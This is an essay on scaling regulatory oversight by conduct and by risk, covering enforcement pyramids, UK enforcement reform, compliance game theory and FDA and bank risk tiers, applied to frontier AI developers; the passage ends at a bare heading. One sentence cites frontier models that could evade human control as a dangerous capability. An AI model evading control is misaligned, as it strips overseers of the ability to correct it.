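# Matching AI Oversight to Risk: Enforcement Pyramids and Tiered Supervision

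## Two ways to scale oversight: by conduct and by risk

Agencies that oversee medicines, care homes, food and banks inspect a firm more often, and demand more information from it, when its products or activities could do more harm. They also treat a firm more harshly when it breaks the rules and refuses to fix the problem. Researchers and lawmakers now propose overseeing the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in a similar way.

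The best-known way to scale oversight by conduct is the enforcement pyramid, a graded set of regulatory responses in which an agency uses the mild ones at the bottom most often and the severe ones at the top least often. Scaling by potential harm relies on risk tiers, which are classes of firms or products that get a set intensity of oversight whatever their conduct. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) lists the pyramid and risk-based regulation as separate approaches to enforcement, with the risk-based approach the more recent. Regulators often combine the two, which can mislead them because a dangerous firm may behave well and a nearly harmless one may be defiant.

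### The pyramid of sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite brought the pyramid to a wide audience in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and then escalate or relax according to how the firm behaves, an approach they called responsive regulation.

Their example has six levels. At the base, an inspector explains the rule, points out the breach and tries to persuade the firm to fix it. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter. A firm that ignores the letter faces a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction. Criminal prosecution comes next. If the firm still does not comply, the agency temporarily shuts the plant or suspends its operating licence, and at the peak it revokes the licence. The width of each level shows its share of enforcement activity, so persuasion is the most common response and revocation the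 rarest.

The middle rungs matter because a regulator with a single drastic power can seldom use it. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an agency that can discipline a television station only by taking it off the air. The public would accept that only for the most extraordinary offences, so a station that commits ordinary ones does not take the agency's threats seriously. With several sanctions, the agency can escalate each time a firm defies it, and Ayres and Braithwaite use game theory to argue that firms will then mostly cooperate at the lowest rung. Fines work on firms that weigh costs against benefits, while suspension and revocation stop firms that do not, or that cannot operate safely however much a fine would hurt.

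Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about the shape of the pyramid than about this list of sanctions. They thought the six rungs might suit workplace safety, environmental or nursing-home regulation, but said outright that the same rungs would not suit banking. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower rungs until they fail. Escalation is not automatic, because the regulator listens to the people involved and chooses flexibly among the strategies.

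### The pyramid of strategies

The sanctions pyramid deals with one firm at a time. Ayres and Braithwaite drew another for whole industries, in which the government changes its method of regulating. It has four levels:

- **Self-regulation.** The government negotiates the goal with the industry and leaves firms to decide how to reach it.
- **Enforced self-regulation.** Each firm must write its own rules, which the government ratifies. If the firm fails to enforce them, the government does.
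- **Command regulation with discretionary punishment.** The government writes the rules, and officials decide whether to punish a breach.
- **Command regulation with mandatory punishment.** The government writes the rules and officials must punish every breach.

Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, because the government shows that it will not back down by making it impossible to do so. Each step up gives the state more power to compel, but also makes regulation more rigid and more hostile. A credible threat to escalate can change behaviour across an industry, since a trade association that fears stricter rules has a reason to discipline members whose conduct might lead to them.

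### Where conduct and risk part ways

Risk tiers scale oversight to the risk a firm poses. Philip Hampton, a British businessman whose review of inspection and enforcement shaped later practice, argued that regulators have scarce resources and should not spend inspections or paperwork on low-risk businesses. *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005) counts a business as low-risk if its work is inherently safe or if it manages the danger well. A firm's tier is set before anyone has broken a rule and mainly determines how closely officials look at the firm, while its place on the sanctions pyramid determines what they do to it after a breach.

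Crossing the two scales gives four cases.

| | Good conduct | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Occasional or random checks, short forms, advice on request | Few routine inspections, but a warning for the known breach and growing penalties if the firm ignores it |
| **High risk** | Frequent, deep inspection and regular reporting, with no sanctions | Frequent, deep inspection, plus sanctions that start higher or rise faster |

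The scales agree in the top-left and bottom-right cells and disagree in the others. Imagine a slaughterhouse that has passed every inspection for ten years. An official who looked only at conduct would leave it alone, although one contaminated batch could still make many people ill. That risk justifies keeping inspectors on site, but it gives no grounds for a fine. Now imagine a pet cemetery that refuses to keep the records the law requires. It does not need monthly visits, but if the regulator ignores the refusal because little is at stake, other firms will learn that they can refuse too.

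The presumption in favour of persuasion is hardest to defend when a firm is both dangerous and defiant. Each step up the enforcement pyramid takes time, and the harm may happen while the regulator waits to see whether its last letter worked.

The two scales are not fully independent, because conduct is evidence about risk. A firm that ignores small rules may well be running its dangerous processes carelessly. Hampton therefore wanted risk assessments to weigh past performance together with potential future harm. This is sensible for tens of thousands of shops and farms, but it works less well where one failure could be a catastrophe. A clean record helps predict how likely an accident is, but not so much how bad it would be. If a regulator combines past performance and potential harm into a single score, years of good behaviour can cancel out the size of the possible disaster. Braithwaite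 (2015), in *Responsive Excellence*, criticises the opposite error. He considers responding to risk important, but argues that current debate narrows responsiveness to risk alone.

### How the ideas entered British practice

The British government asked Hampton in 2004 to find ways to cut the cost of inspection and enforcement without weakening protection. His review covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than three million inspections a year. Thirty-six of the national regulators used some form of risk assessment, but only 25 rewarded good performers with fewer visits or lighter reporting.

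Much of the inspection effort went to the wrong places. In 2002–03 trading standards officers, local officials who check things like weights and measures, made 35,000 inspections of high-risk premises, reaching only 60 per cent of them, and more than 71,000 inspections of low-risk ones. The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution and waste, was inspecting one pet cemetery eight times a year. After auditors criticised the agency, it adopted a risk assessment for waste sites and cut its inspections of them by a third, from 125,000 to 84,000. These figures do not show whether the sites became cleaner or dirtier.

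Hampton found penalties too weak as well. One man accepted £60,000 to dump toxic waste and was fined £30,000. Incinerating the waste after officials recovered it cost £167,000. Hampton recommended that regulators inspect only when they have a reason, and that penalties follow a sliding scale, quick and easy for most breaches and tougher for businesses that persistently break the rules. The government accepted all 35 recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*.

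The Hampton Report combined risk-based inspection with graded sanctions but did not clearly separate the two. It credited Ayres and Braithwaite with the enforcement pyramid, then described regulators as moving up it according to the seriousness of the risk as well as the firm's non-compliance, with penalties for "more risky businesses". In Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book, regulators move up the pyramid mainly because a firm has failed to respond to a milder measure.

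Richard Macrory, a professor of environmental law, took up the sanctions half of the programme. In *Regulatory Justice*, Macrory (2006) counted at least 400,000 warning letters, 145,000 statutory notices and 25,000 prosecutions a year. These totals form a pyramid, with fewer actions at each more severe level. Yet many regulators told Macrory that they had few options except prosecution when advice failed, which suggests that the national totals hid agencies with no intermediate sanctions. Macrory's sample pyramid had seven levels, adding enforcement notices to the familiar six. He also relaxed the rule of starting at the bottom, since regulators usually choose their starting level based on the nature of the offence, the seriousness of its consequences and the offender's intent.

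Parliament supplied middle rungs in the *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008*. Ministers may, by order, give a regulator four kinds of civil sanction:

- A fixed monetary penalty, of an amount set in advance.
- A "discretionary requirement", which may be a penalty of an amount the regulator chooses, or an instruction to stop the offence recurring or to repair the damage.
- A stop notice, which bans an activity until the firm has taken specified steps.
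- An enforcement undertaking, in which the firm itself offers to put things right.

Some of the Act's details follow the pyramid's logic. A firm that obeys an instruction with no variable penalty attached cannot later be convicted for the same act, but if it disobeys, it may be prosecuted. Before imposing either kind of penalty or an instruction, the regulator must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the firm committed an offence, and must give it a chance to object.

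Stop notices depend on both conduct and risk. The regulator must reasonably believe that the activity is causing serious harm, or presents a significant risk of it, and that it involves or is likely to involve an offence. The regulator therefore cannot use a stop notice against an activity, however dangerous, that breaks none of the laws the Act covers. Regulators gained their powers piecemeal. *The Environmental Civil Sanctions (England) Order 2010* gave them to the Environment Agency and to Natural England, the conservation body, from April 2010.

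### The regulators with a track record

Experience of graded oversight comes largely from medicine, care homes, food and banking. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether new drugs and the riskier medical devices may go on sale, and inspects the factories that make them. American state inspectors check nursing homes against federal standards, while England's Care Quality Commission inspects and rates care homes. Much of the 1992 book draws on Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing-home inspectors in the United States and Australia. Britain's Food Standards Agency monitors the local authorities that carry out most food inspections. Bodies such as the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority examine how banks manage their money and risks.

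Much of this work is supervision, meaning continuing oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, centres its definition on the same two powers. A supervisor can ask about a weakness before it becomes a breach, which suits firms that are dangerous but well behaved. But without the threat of punishment to back their discretion, supervisors risk becoming "mere well-informed spectators" to a disaster, as *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts it.

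### What there is to regulate in AI

Only a few companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are leading examples. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control.

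The word "could" matters in that definition because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and Anderljung and colleagues want precautions to apply before anyone knows whether a given model has them. They admit they cannot say exactly where "sufficiently dangerous" begins. Developers and regulators try to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards or oversight should apply. Several laws use the amount of computing that went into training a model as a rough stand-in for dangerous ability. Much of the work of overseeing a new AI model is finding out what could go wrong, which a slaughterhouse inspector already knows.

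Oversight by conduct and oversight by risk also apply to different things. A regulator can fine a company for concealing test results or ignoring a warning, whereas a capability threshold applies to a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for aiming regulation at the large companies that build the most powerful models, as American law does in insurance and financial services, because rules tied to particular models or uses may miss the most worrying risks. Regulators would still need to know what each company's models can do.

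It would also have to look beyond public release. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, supervised access for defensive security work. Federal regulators called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury the day Anthropic announced the scheme, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. A developer can also put a model to work on its own software and research before any outsider has access, and someone could steal the model at that stage. Anderljung and colleagues therefore argue for oversight during development, at deployment and afterwards. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* suggests barring companies from training a model above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision, which would start early enough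 to cover all these stages.

The United States used a mixture of approaches in 2026. ARI (2026), a policy group, wrote in August that three states had passed laws on safety frameworks, in which developers state the capability thresholds they test for and what they will do when a model reaches one. ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards for these frameworks, which would move the industry towards enforced self-regulation. It also reported that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A blocked developer cannot tell whether officials object to the model's abilities or the company's conduct, or whether better conduct would help.

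The few frontier developers all plausibly belong in the high-risk row of the table, so a risk tier does little to rank them. It mainly separates them from the far larger number of companies that build smaller models or use other people's. Any differences in how frontier developers are treated would have to depend on what each new model can do and how each company behaves.

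## Why regulators start with persuasion and escalate

One of the main arguments for starting with persuasion assumes that firms care only about money, even though persuasion looks naive with such firms.

### When breaking a rule pays

Consider a firm that meets a regulator only once and weighs its gain from breaking a rule against the penalty it expects. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, write the expected penalty as a product of three numbers. A firm that cares only about money will obey when that product exceeds its gain:

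D × P × S > G

Here D is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, P is the chance that it punishes a breach it has detected, S is what the punishment costs the firm, and G is the firm's gain.

Suppose skipping a safety test saves a firm $1 million. If inspectors catch one such breach in five and punish half of those they catch, the firm faces a 10 per cent chance of punishment, and only a penalty above $10 million will deter it. A smaller penalty would be enough if the agency inspected more, but inspections cost money. On this reasoning, the agency should spend its whole budget on catching and punishing breaches, and none on persuasion.

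### The repeated game

Most regulators deal with the same firms for years, which changes the incentives on both sides. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. In each round, the firm complies or evades, while the agency either cooperates by enforcing flexibly or enforces every rule to the letter. Neither knows the other's choice until the round is over. Ayres and Braithwaite built on this model.

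Scholz based the figures loosely on two Californian air pollution cases. In one, a firm changed its production process with the agency's tacit consent and cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at a much lower cost. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it inefficiently. The two remaining outcomes are hypothetical. Each cell gives the firm's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution.

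| | Agency cooperates | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

In a single round, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency cuts another 25 tons by enforcing strictly, whatever the other does. They therefore end up in the bottom-right cell, although both prefer the top-left one.

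The agency and the firm can escape a cycle of evasion and strict enforcement if the agency plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the firm's previous move. A firm that evades saves money for one year, then faces strict enforcement until it complies again.

Whether this is enough depends on the firm's discount factor, w. This is the value the firm puts today on a dollar in the next round, multiplied by the chance that there will be a next round. Call the firm's payoffs, in millions of dollars, t = −1 for evading a cooperative agency, r = −2 for mutual cooperation, p = −3 for mutual hostility and s = −4 for complying under strict enforcement. Against a tit-for-tat agency:

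- Complying in every round is worth r + wr + w²r + … = r/(1 − w).
- Evading in every round is worth t + wp + w²p + … = t + wp/(1 − w).

Setting the first above the second and rearranging gives

w > (t − r)/(t − p) = 1/2.

The firm could also evade every second round, but steady compliance is better only if w > (t − r)/(r − s). A firm that has already evaded could return to compliance, which means complying for one round while the agency is still strict. This is better than continuing to evade if w > (p − s)/(r − s). With these figures both thresholds are again 0.5, so any firm with a higher discount factor does best by complying.

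Scholz put the cost of capital for an average industrial company at up to 20 per cent a year, which gives a discount factor (w) of about 0.8. Such a company complies, because complying forever costs $10 million in present value and evading forever costs $13 million. A firm with a w of 0.4 evades, because complying costs it $3.3 million and evading costs $3 million.

The agency has to forgive evaders as well as retaliate against them, because firms that were blacklisted permanently would have no reason to start complying. Cooperation must also benefit the firm. In another of Scholz's examples, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms meet its goals by methods that cut their costs by 10 per cent. The agency can also reward firms with fewer inspections, an idea central to Winston Harrington's inspection model.

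Better monitoring can backfire if it catches more lapses by cooperative firms but not by evasive ones. In the same example, this kind of improvement raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.92, because freedom from close supervision is part of the reward for cooperating. Regulators of very dangerous products will want to watch even the best-behaved firms closely, so they must find another way to reward them.

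### Firms in a race

Scholz expected a firm on the verge of bankruptcy to evade regulation, because it cares little about future rewards. He also cited research that found that firms that had fallen behind their peers were the most likely to break the law.

Competition between AI developers could have a similar effect. If a developer with a w of 0.8 sees an even chance that a rival will take the whole market before the regulator's next move, its w falls to 0.4 and evasion becomes the better choice. Competition can also raise the temptation to evade. If evasion brings in an extra $500,000 by letting the developer beat a rival to market, t rises to −0.5 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With a w of 0.8, the developer might still comply if the regulator noticed evasion within a year. If noticing took two years, w would drop to 0.64 and the developer would evade.

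Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model such a race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers who take precautions pay for them and move more slowly, the first to finish wins a large prize, and a winner who skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, private and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, developers choose safety on their own. Below it, they are collectively better off taking the risk, so punishing every unsafe act makes them worse off.

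That last result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings but does not hurt bystanders. A regulator of frontier AI would worry mostly about bystanders. Han and colleagues suggest letting developers choose whether to make a mutual pledge of safe conduct, and punishing only those who break it. In the range where private and collective interests conflict, this produced more safety than punishment alone. But a developer that refused to pledge could take any risk without penalty.

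### Firms that do not only count money

Ayres and Braithwaite also recommend tit-for-tat, for the additional reason that firms have mixed motives. In years of fieldwork on drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite met managers who took expensive steps to comply even when they knew the risk of punishment was close to zero. When asked why, some answered "because it is the law". Other managers cared only about profit, and many switched between the two attitudes. A regulator that begins with punishment insults managers who were trying to do the right thing and makes them less willing to cooperate, but if it never punishes, profit-seekers exploit it. Starting with persuasion and escalating against those who abuse it suits both kinds of manager, so the regulator does not have to guess which kind it is facing.

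Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey as long as the threat to punish the 5 per cent was convincing. These figures are his impression, not measurements, but they show why punishing a few firms might affect whether many others obey.

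Persuasion is also cheaper than punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors and directors of nursing take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office would not pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. In American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from someone on the staff. People have less reason to talk if they expect punishment, but informers also need to believe that the regulator will sometimes punish, because they talk partly to avoid being punished themselves.

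Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will sometimes fail. A profit-maximising firm that will never deal with the regulator again has no reason to respond to persuasion, and some owners resent government so much that they would rather lose the business than obey. The regulator needs the sanctions at the top of the pyramid for these cases.

### The big stick and its limits

Ayres and Braithwaite expected severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid to keep most enforcement at the bottom, because a firm that knows how far the agency can go will prefer to settle early. They called such an agency a "benign big gun". The name came from a study of 96 Australian regulators, in which one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks and seize gold, but preferred quiet pressure. The study could not show whether these agencies achieved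 more than the others. An agency may never use its powers because firms obey it or because it is afraid to act.

A sanction too drastic to use, like taking a television station off the air, makes a weak threat, because a firm weighs it by the chance that the regulator will carry it out. If closure would cost the firm $1 billion but the regulator has a one in a thousand chance of ordering it, the firm's expected loss is $1 million. A $5 million fine that the regulator would impose half the time carries an expected loss of $2.5 million. Ayres and Braithwaite point to criminal justice, where juries will not convict if they find the sentence excessive, and many police officers will not arrest drunk drivers who face mandatory prison. Baldwin and Black give revoking a major utility's licence as another example. A regulator would face the same problem with an AI developer whose models hospitals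 and banks depended on.

Intermediate steps are easier to use, and they also discourage stalling. Without them, a firm can gain by negotiating over a rule instead of obeying it, because each month of negotiation postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Escalating penalties and more frequent inspections remove that gain.

In Scholz's model, firms are encouraged to cooperate by the gap between the penalties that cooperative and evasive firms can expect, so raising every penalty equally would not help. When Scholz added a $1,000 sanction with discounts of up to $600 for good conduct and lighter enforcement, the threshold fell from 0.67 to 0.24. Doubling the sanction without changing the discounts would not have changed the threshold.

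*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, a later work in the same tradition, draws on research showing that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that adding a violent wing to a peaceful movement makes the movement less effective. The article concludes that this refutes the big gun as a general theory of how to regulate social action. The finding undercuts the assumption that a harsher peak always strengthens the persuasion below it, although armed revolt is very different from licence revocation.

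### Testing the theory on nursing homes

Braithwaite and Makkai tested the deterrence condition where they thought it was most likely to work. An Australian nursing home had about 40 staff, and its director of nursing controlled nearly everything, so a threat that worried the director should have changed how the home was run. Between May 1988 and March 1990, the researchers' team interviewed the directors of 410 homes after government inspectors had rated the homes on 31 standards covering matters such as health care, privacy and safety. In the random part of the sample, 96 per cent of homes took part.

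The directors estimated the chance that the government would find out if their home kept failing six standards, the chance that it would then impose each available sanction, and how much each sanction would hurt. On average, they put the chance of federal detection at 76 per cent and the chance of losing all federal funding after detection at 42 per cent. Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied these estimates, much as in the inequality above, and compared the results with each home's compliance.

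The expected cost of punishment did not explain which homes complied. The evidence partly supported an effect from the likelihood of detection, but not from the likelihood or severity of sanctions. Deterrence worked no better on for-profit homes than on charities, on owners than on employees, or on directors who said they often thought about sanctions than on those who did not.

This is strong evidence against relying on the deterrence condition alone, since the setting favoured deterrence. It is much weaker evidence about escalation, because the interviews took place before the government had taken formal action against any of the homes under its new standards, so the directors were guessing about federal threats.

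In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), a further study of the same 410 homes, Braithwaite and Makkai found that homes improved after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. They concluded that regulators should try dialogue and trust first and escalate when a firm abuses that trust. The finding supports starting with dialogue and trust more than it supports escalating. Inspectors also showed less trust in homes that seemed likely to slip into poor care, so some of the homes they trusted might have improved anyway.

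### Testing the theory on competition law

*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) tested the theory more directly, using businesses' accounts of how Australia's competition regulator reacted to them during investigation and enforcement. The study separated two versions of responsiveness. Under tit-for-tat, the agency gets tougher when a firm resists and eases off when the firm cooperates. Under restorative justice, the agency shows disapproval of the breach but treats the firm with respect and tries to get the harm repaired.

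The study found little evidence that tit-for-tat was happening. Where it did happen, there was a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but not their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that restorative treatment improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour. Because tit-for-tat was so rare, the study is better evidence of how seldom a regulator follows the theory than of what would happen if it did. It also relies on firms' perceptions, and a firm under investigation may not notice that an official has decided to go easy on it.

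In a separate article on the same regulator, Parker and Nielsen reported that businesses that saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes and managed compliance better. Only a minority saw it as responsive. Managing compliance means having internal systems for obeying the law. *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, their survey of 999 of the largest Australian businesses, also examined these systems. A company can have an excellent compliance manual and still fix prices, so such systems don't guarantee that it obeys the law.

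Regulators have used the theory widely, and *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Ivec, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2015) reviews many of these uses. On his website, Braithwaite cites a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues as evidence that the approach works. To support the pyramid fully, though, research would have to show that the order of the measures matters, as well as that regulators benefit from having several.

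### Objections from practice

Baldwin and Black drew their criticisms partly from fifty interviews at Britain's environment department, Defra, in 2005. They argue that many firms respond less to the regulator than to competition or their industry's habits. If a regulator knows that most offenders in a sector ignore advice, it wastes time by starting with advice and should begin higher up the pyramid. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, question the belief that firms weigh costs against gains and that higher sanctions therefore automatically produce more compliance.

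Braithwaite has since accepted part of this. In his later work, regulators still open with negotiation, but they then keep talking to virtuous firms, deter calculating ones, and revoke the licences of incompetent or irrational ones. This requires officials to recognise which kind of firm they are dealing with. Other research, some of it Braithwaite's own, casts doubt on whether firms divide so neatly.

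A harder problem is that many regulators cannot play the repeated game. A regulator that does not know whether a firm cheated cannot copy its last move. Defra's fisheries inspectors, for example, policed boats that moved constantly and could land their catch at many points along the coast. They could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, and auditors thought it impossible to determine how many offences went undetected. Responsibility may also be spread over several bodies, as when Defra, local councils and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping, so offenders could receive conflicting signals. Even a regulator that knows about a breach may lack a suitable sanction or the political support to use it. After a prosecution, the two sides may find it hard to return to friendly persuasion.

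Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky proposed a three-sided pyramid, in which trade associations and companies can apply pressure when the state has no suitable sanction. Baldwin and Black see some promise in this, but warn that regulators often lack the time and information to coordinate so many parties.

Frontier AI fits the repeated game better than fishing does in one respect, because there are few developers and a regulator could meet each of them often. But meetings alone would not reveal whether a developer had hidden a test result or give the regulator a sanction it could use.

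### Is persuasion unfair to victims?

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, objects that the pyramid ties punishment to cooperation instead of harm. Under a strict reading of the theory, a company that poisons a river, apologises and promises to do better gets advice, while a small workshop that misfiles a form and argues about it gets a fine. People who lived by the river could fairly complain that the regulator gave more weight to the company's attitude than to the harm it had done them.

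Ayres and Braithwaite's argument about cost is a partial answer. Money that a regulator saves on litigation can pay for more inspections, which may protect other people but doesn't help those already harmed. Ayres and Braithwaite also want public interest groups to have a legal role in enforcement, so that the firm and the regulator are not the only parties involved. Critics reply that such groups may not represent the people they speak for, and could become unofficial regulators or stall the process. Written guidelines could make treatment more consistent, but Baldwin and Black warn that they may also make a flexible system bureaucratic.

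Macrory's version of the pyramid deals with the complaint more directly, since the seriousness of the offence helps set the starting level. The firm's cooperation can then determine whether the regulator moves up or down. The polluter would first face a penalty, however sincere its apology, while the workshop would first receive a letter. Where a risk could be catastrophic, Baldwin and Black would allow the regulator to go straight to the upper levels.

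## How health, food and bank regulators sort firms into risk tiers

A regulator that wants to be strictest with the most dangerous firms cannot observe danger directly, so it sorts firms by something it can observe, such as the kind of product they make, their size, a score built from many indicators, or their past record. Product and size are quick to check and hard to dispute, but crude. A score uses more information, but may not predict anything. A past record is evidence about the firm itself, but it depends on someone having checked the firm's conduct.

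### Medical devices: sorting by product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers simple devices such as bandages and tongue depressors, most of which companies can sell without prior review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could cause serious injury if they fail, such as pacemakers.

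The classes differ most in the evidence they require. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA has 180 days to review an application but generally takes longer, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*. Most Class II devices that need review take a faster route called 510(k). Their makers must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and generally do not have to run clinical trials. Nearly all medical devices that use AI have come through 510(k), many with little or no prior clinical evaluation, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

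In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked to review the 510(k) route, concluded that the route could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness. Under 510(k), the FDA checks whether a device resembles an older one, and nobody had systematically assessed many of the older ones. The institute recommended replacing 510(k), though it did not say that devices already on the market were unsafe. The FDA replied that it was open to improving the route but did not think it should be eliminated.

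Recall figures seem to support the institute. Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the device had a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death. According to the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, the device had come through 510(k) in 80 of them, or 71 per cent. Zuckerman and colleagues thought the fuller review might have exposed some of the dangers sooner, although small trials could have missed them too.

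Far more devices take the 510(k) route than premarket approval, so 510(k) would produce most of the recalls even if its devices were safer. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) allowed for this in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* by comparing the hazard of recall, meaning the chance of one at any given time, across 28,556 devices. Although 97 per cent of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall compared with 510(k) devices.

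We would expect this if the classes separated more dangerous devices from less dangerous ones, but it does not show that each class faces the right evidence requirements. Trials might already be preventing some pacemaker failures, and requiring them for some Class II devices might reduce failures there too.

The FDA has also cleared some Class III devices through 510(k) instead of requiring premarket approval. Between 2003 and 2007 it considered 342 such submissions and cleared 228 of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FDA should either move these devices to a lower class or require premarket approval. Thirteen of the 80 recalled devices in Zuckerman's count were Class III devices cleared through 510(k).

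Recall rates also differ widely among devices cleared through the 510(k) route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* covers 48,376 clearances from 2008 to 2023. Manufacturers recalled 6.2 per cent of the plastic surgery devices and 11.4 per cent of the rest. Among the plastic surgery devices, the rate ran from 4.1 per cent for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6 per cent for implants and fixation devices, although there were only 41 implants and fixation devices.

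### Banks: sorting by size

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required stricter rules for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to apply the stricter rules to companies with at least $100 billion in some circumstances. The Fed and the other banking agencies then replaced the single tier with four, which took effect in 2020. The Fed's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) sets out which firms belong in each tier, and the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) describes the main requirements.

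| Category | Which banks | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| **IV** | At least $100 billion in assets | A stress test by the Fed every two years; rules on holding enough cash and easily sold assets |
| **III** | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | A stress test by the Fed every year and one by the bank every other year; tighter cash rules; an extra limit on borrowing |
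| **II** | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | A stress test by the bank every year; capital must reflect unrealised gains and losses on some securities |
| **I** | Global systemically important banks | An additional capital surcharge and a reserve of debt that can absorb losses |

A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Short-term wholesale funding is money that a bank borrows from large lenders, who can withdraw it quickly. The $75 billion thresholds can put a bank in a higher category than its total assets would, but total assets determine the category for most banks.

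For the largest banks the Fed uses a more elaborate calculation. It gives equal weight to a bank's size, its ties to other financial firms, the difficulty of replacing its services, its complexity and its cross-border business. These five categories contain twelve indicators. For each, the bank divides its own figure by a global total, and it then combines the results:

score = 10,000 × the sum of (weight × bank's figure ÷ global total)

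A bank with 1.3 per cent of the global total on every indicator would score 130, the threshold at which the Fed classes a bank as globally important. A bank that reaches this threshold then calculates a second score, which measures its reliance on short-term wholesale funding instead of how hard it would be to replace. The second score also multiplies the other figures by fixed coefficients instead of comparing them with global totals. The bank must meet the larger of the surcharges implied by the two scores.

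On the second score, the surcharge starts at 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones, and rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points. A bank's surcharge therefore rises from 3 to 3.5 per cent when its score goes from 629 to 630. If it has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it must then hold another $5 billion in capital. In March 2026 the Fed proposed making these jumps smaller. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) puts the new steps at a tenth of a percentage point and estimates that the whole proposal would cut the average surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent.

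Critics object that size is too weak a measure of danger. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* calls size a rough proxy for complexity, ties to other firms and operational risk, and cites the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks in 2023. A regulator can use size to estimate roughly how much damage a failure would do, but not how likely a failure is.

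The Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* compares a $10 billion asset limit with a more detailed definition as ways to identify community banks, which are small lenders with conventional business. It argues that more precise definitions may be more burdensome to apply without sorting banks much more accurately. This defence of size limits is strongest for small, ordinary banks, since a size limit would misplace banks with unusual business.

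### Hospitals: sorting by score

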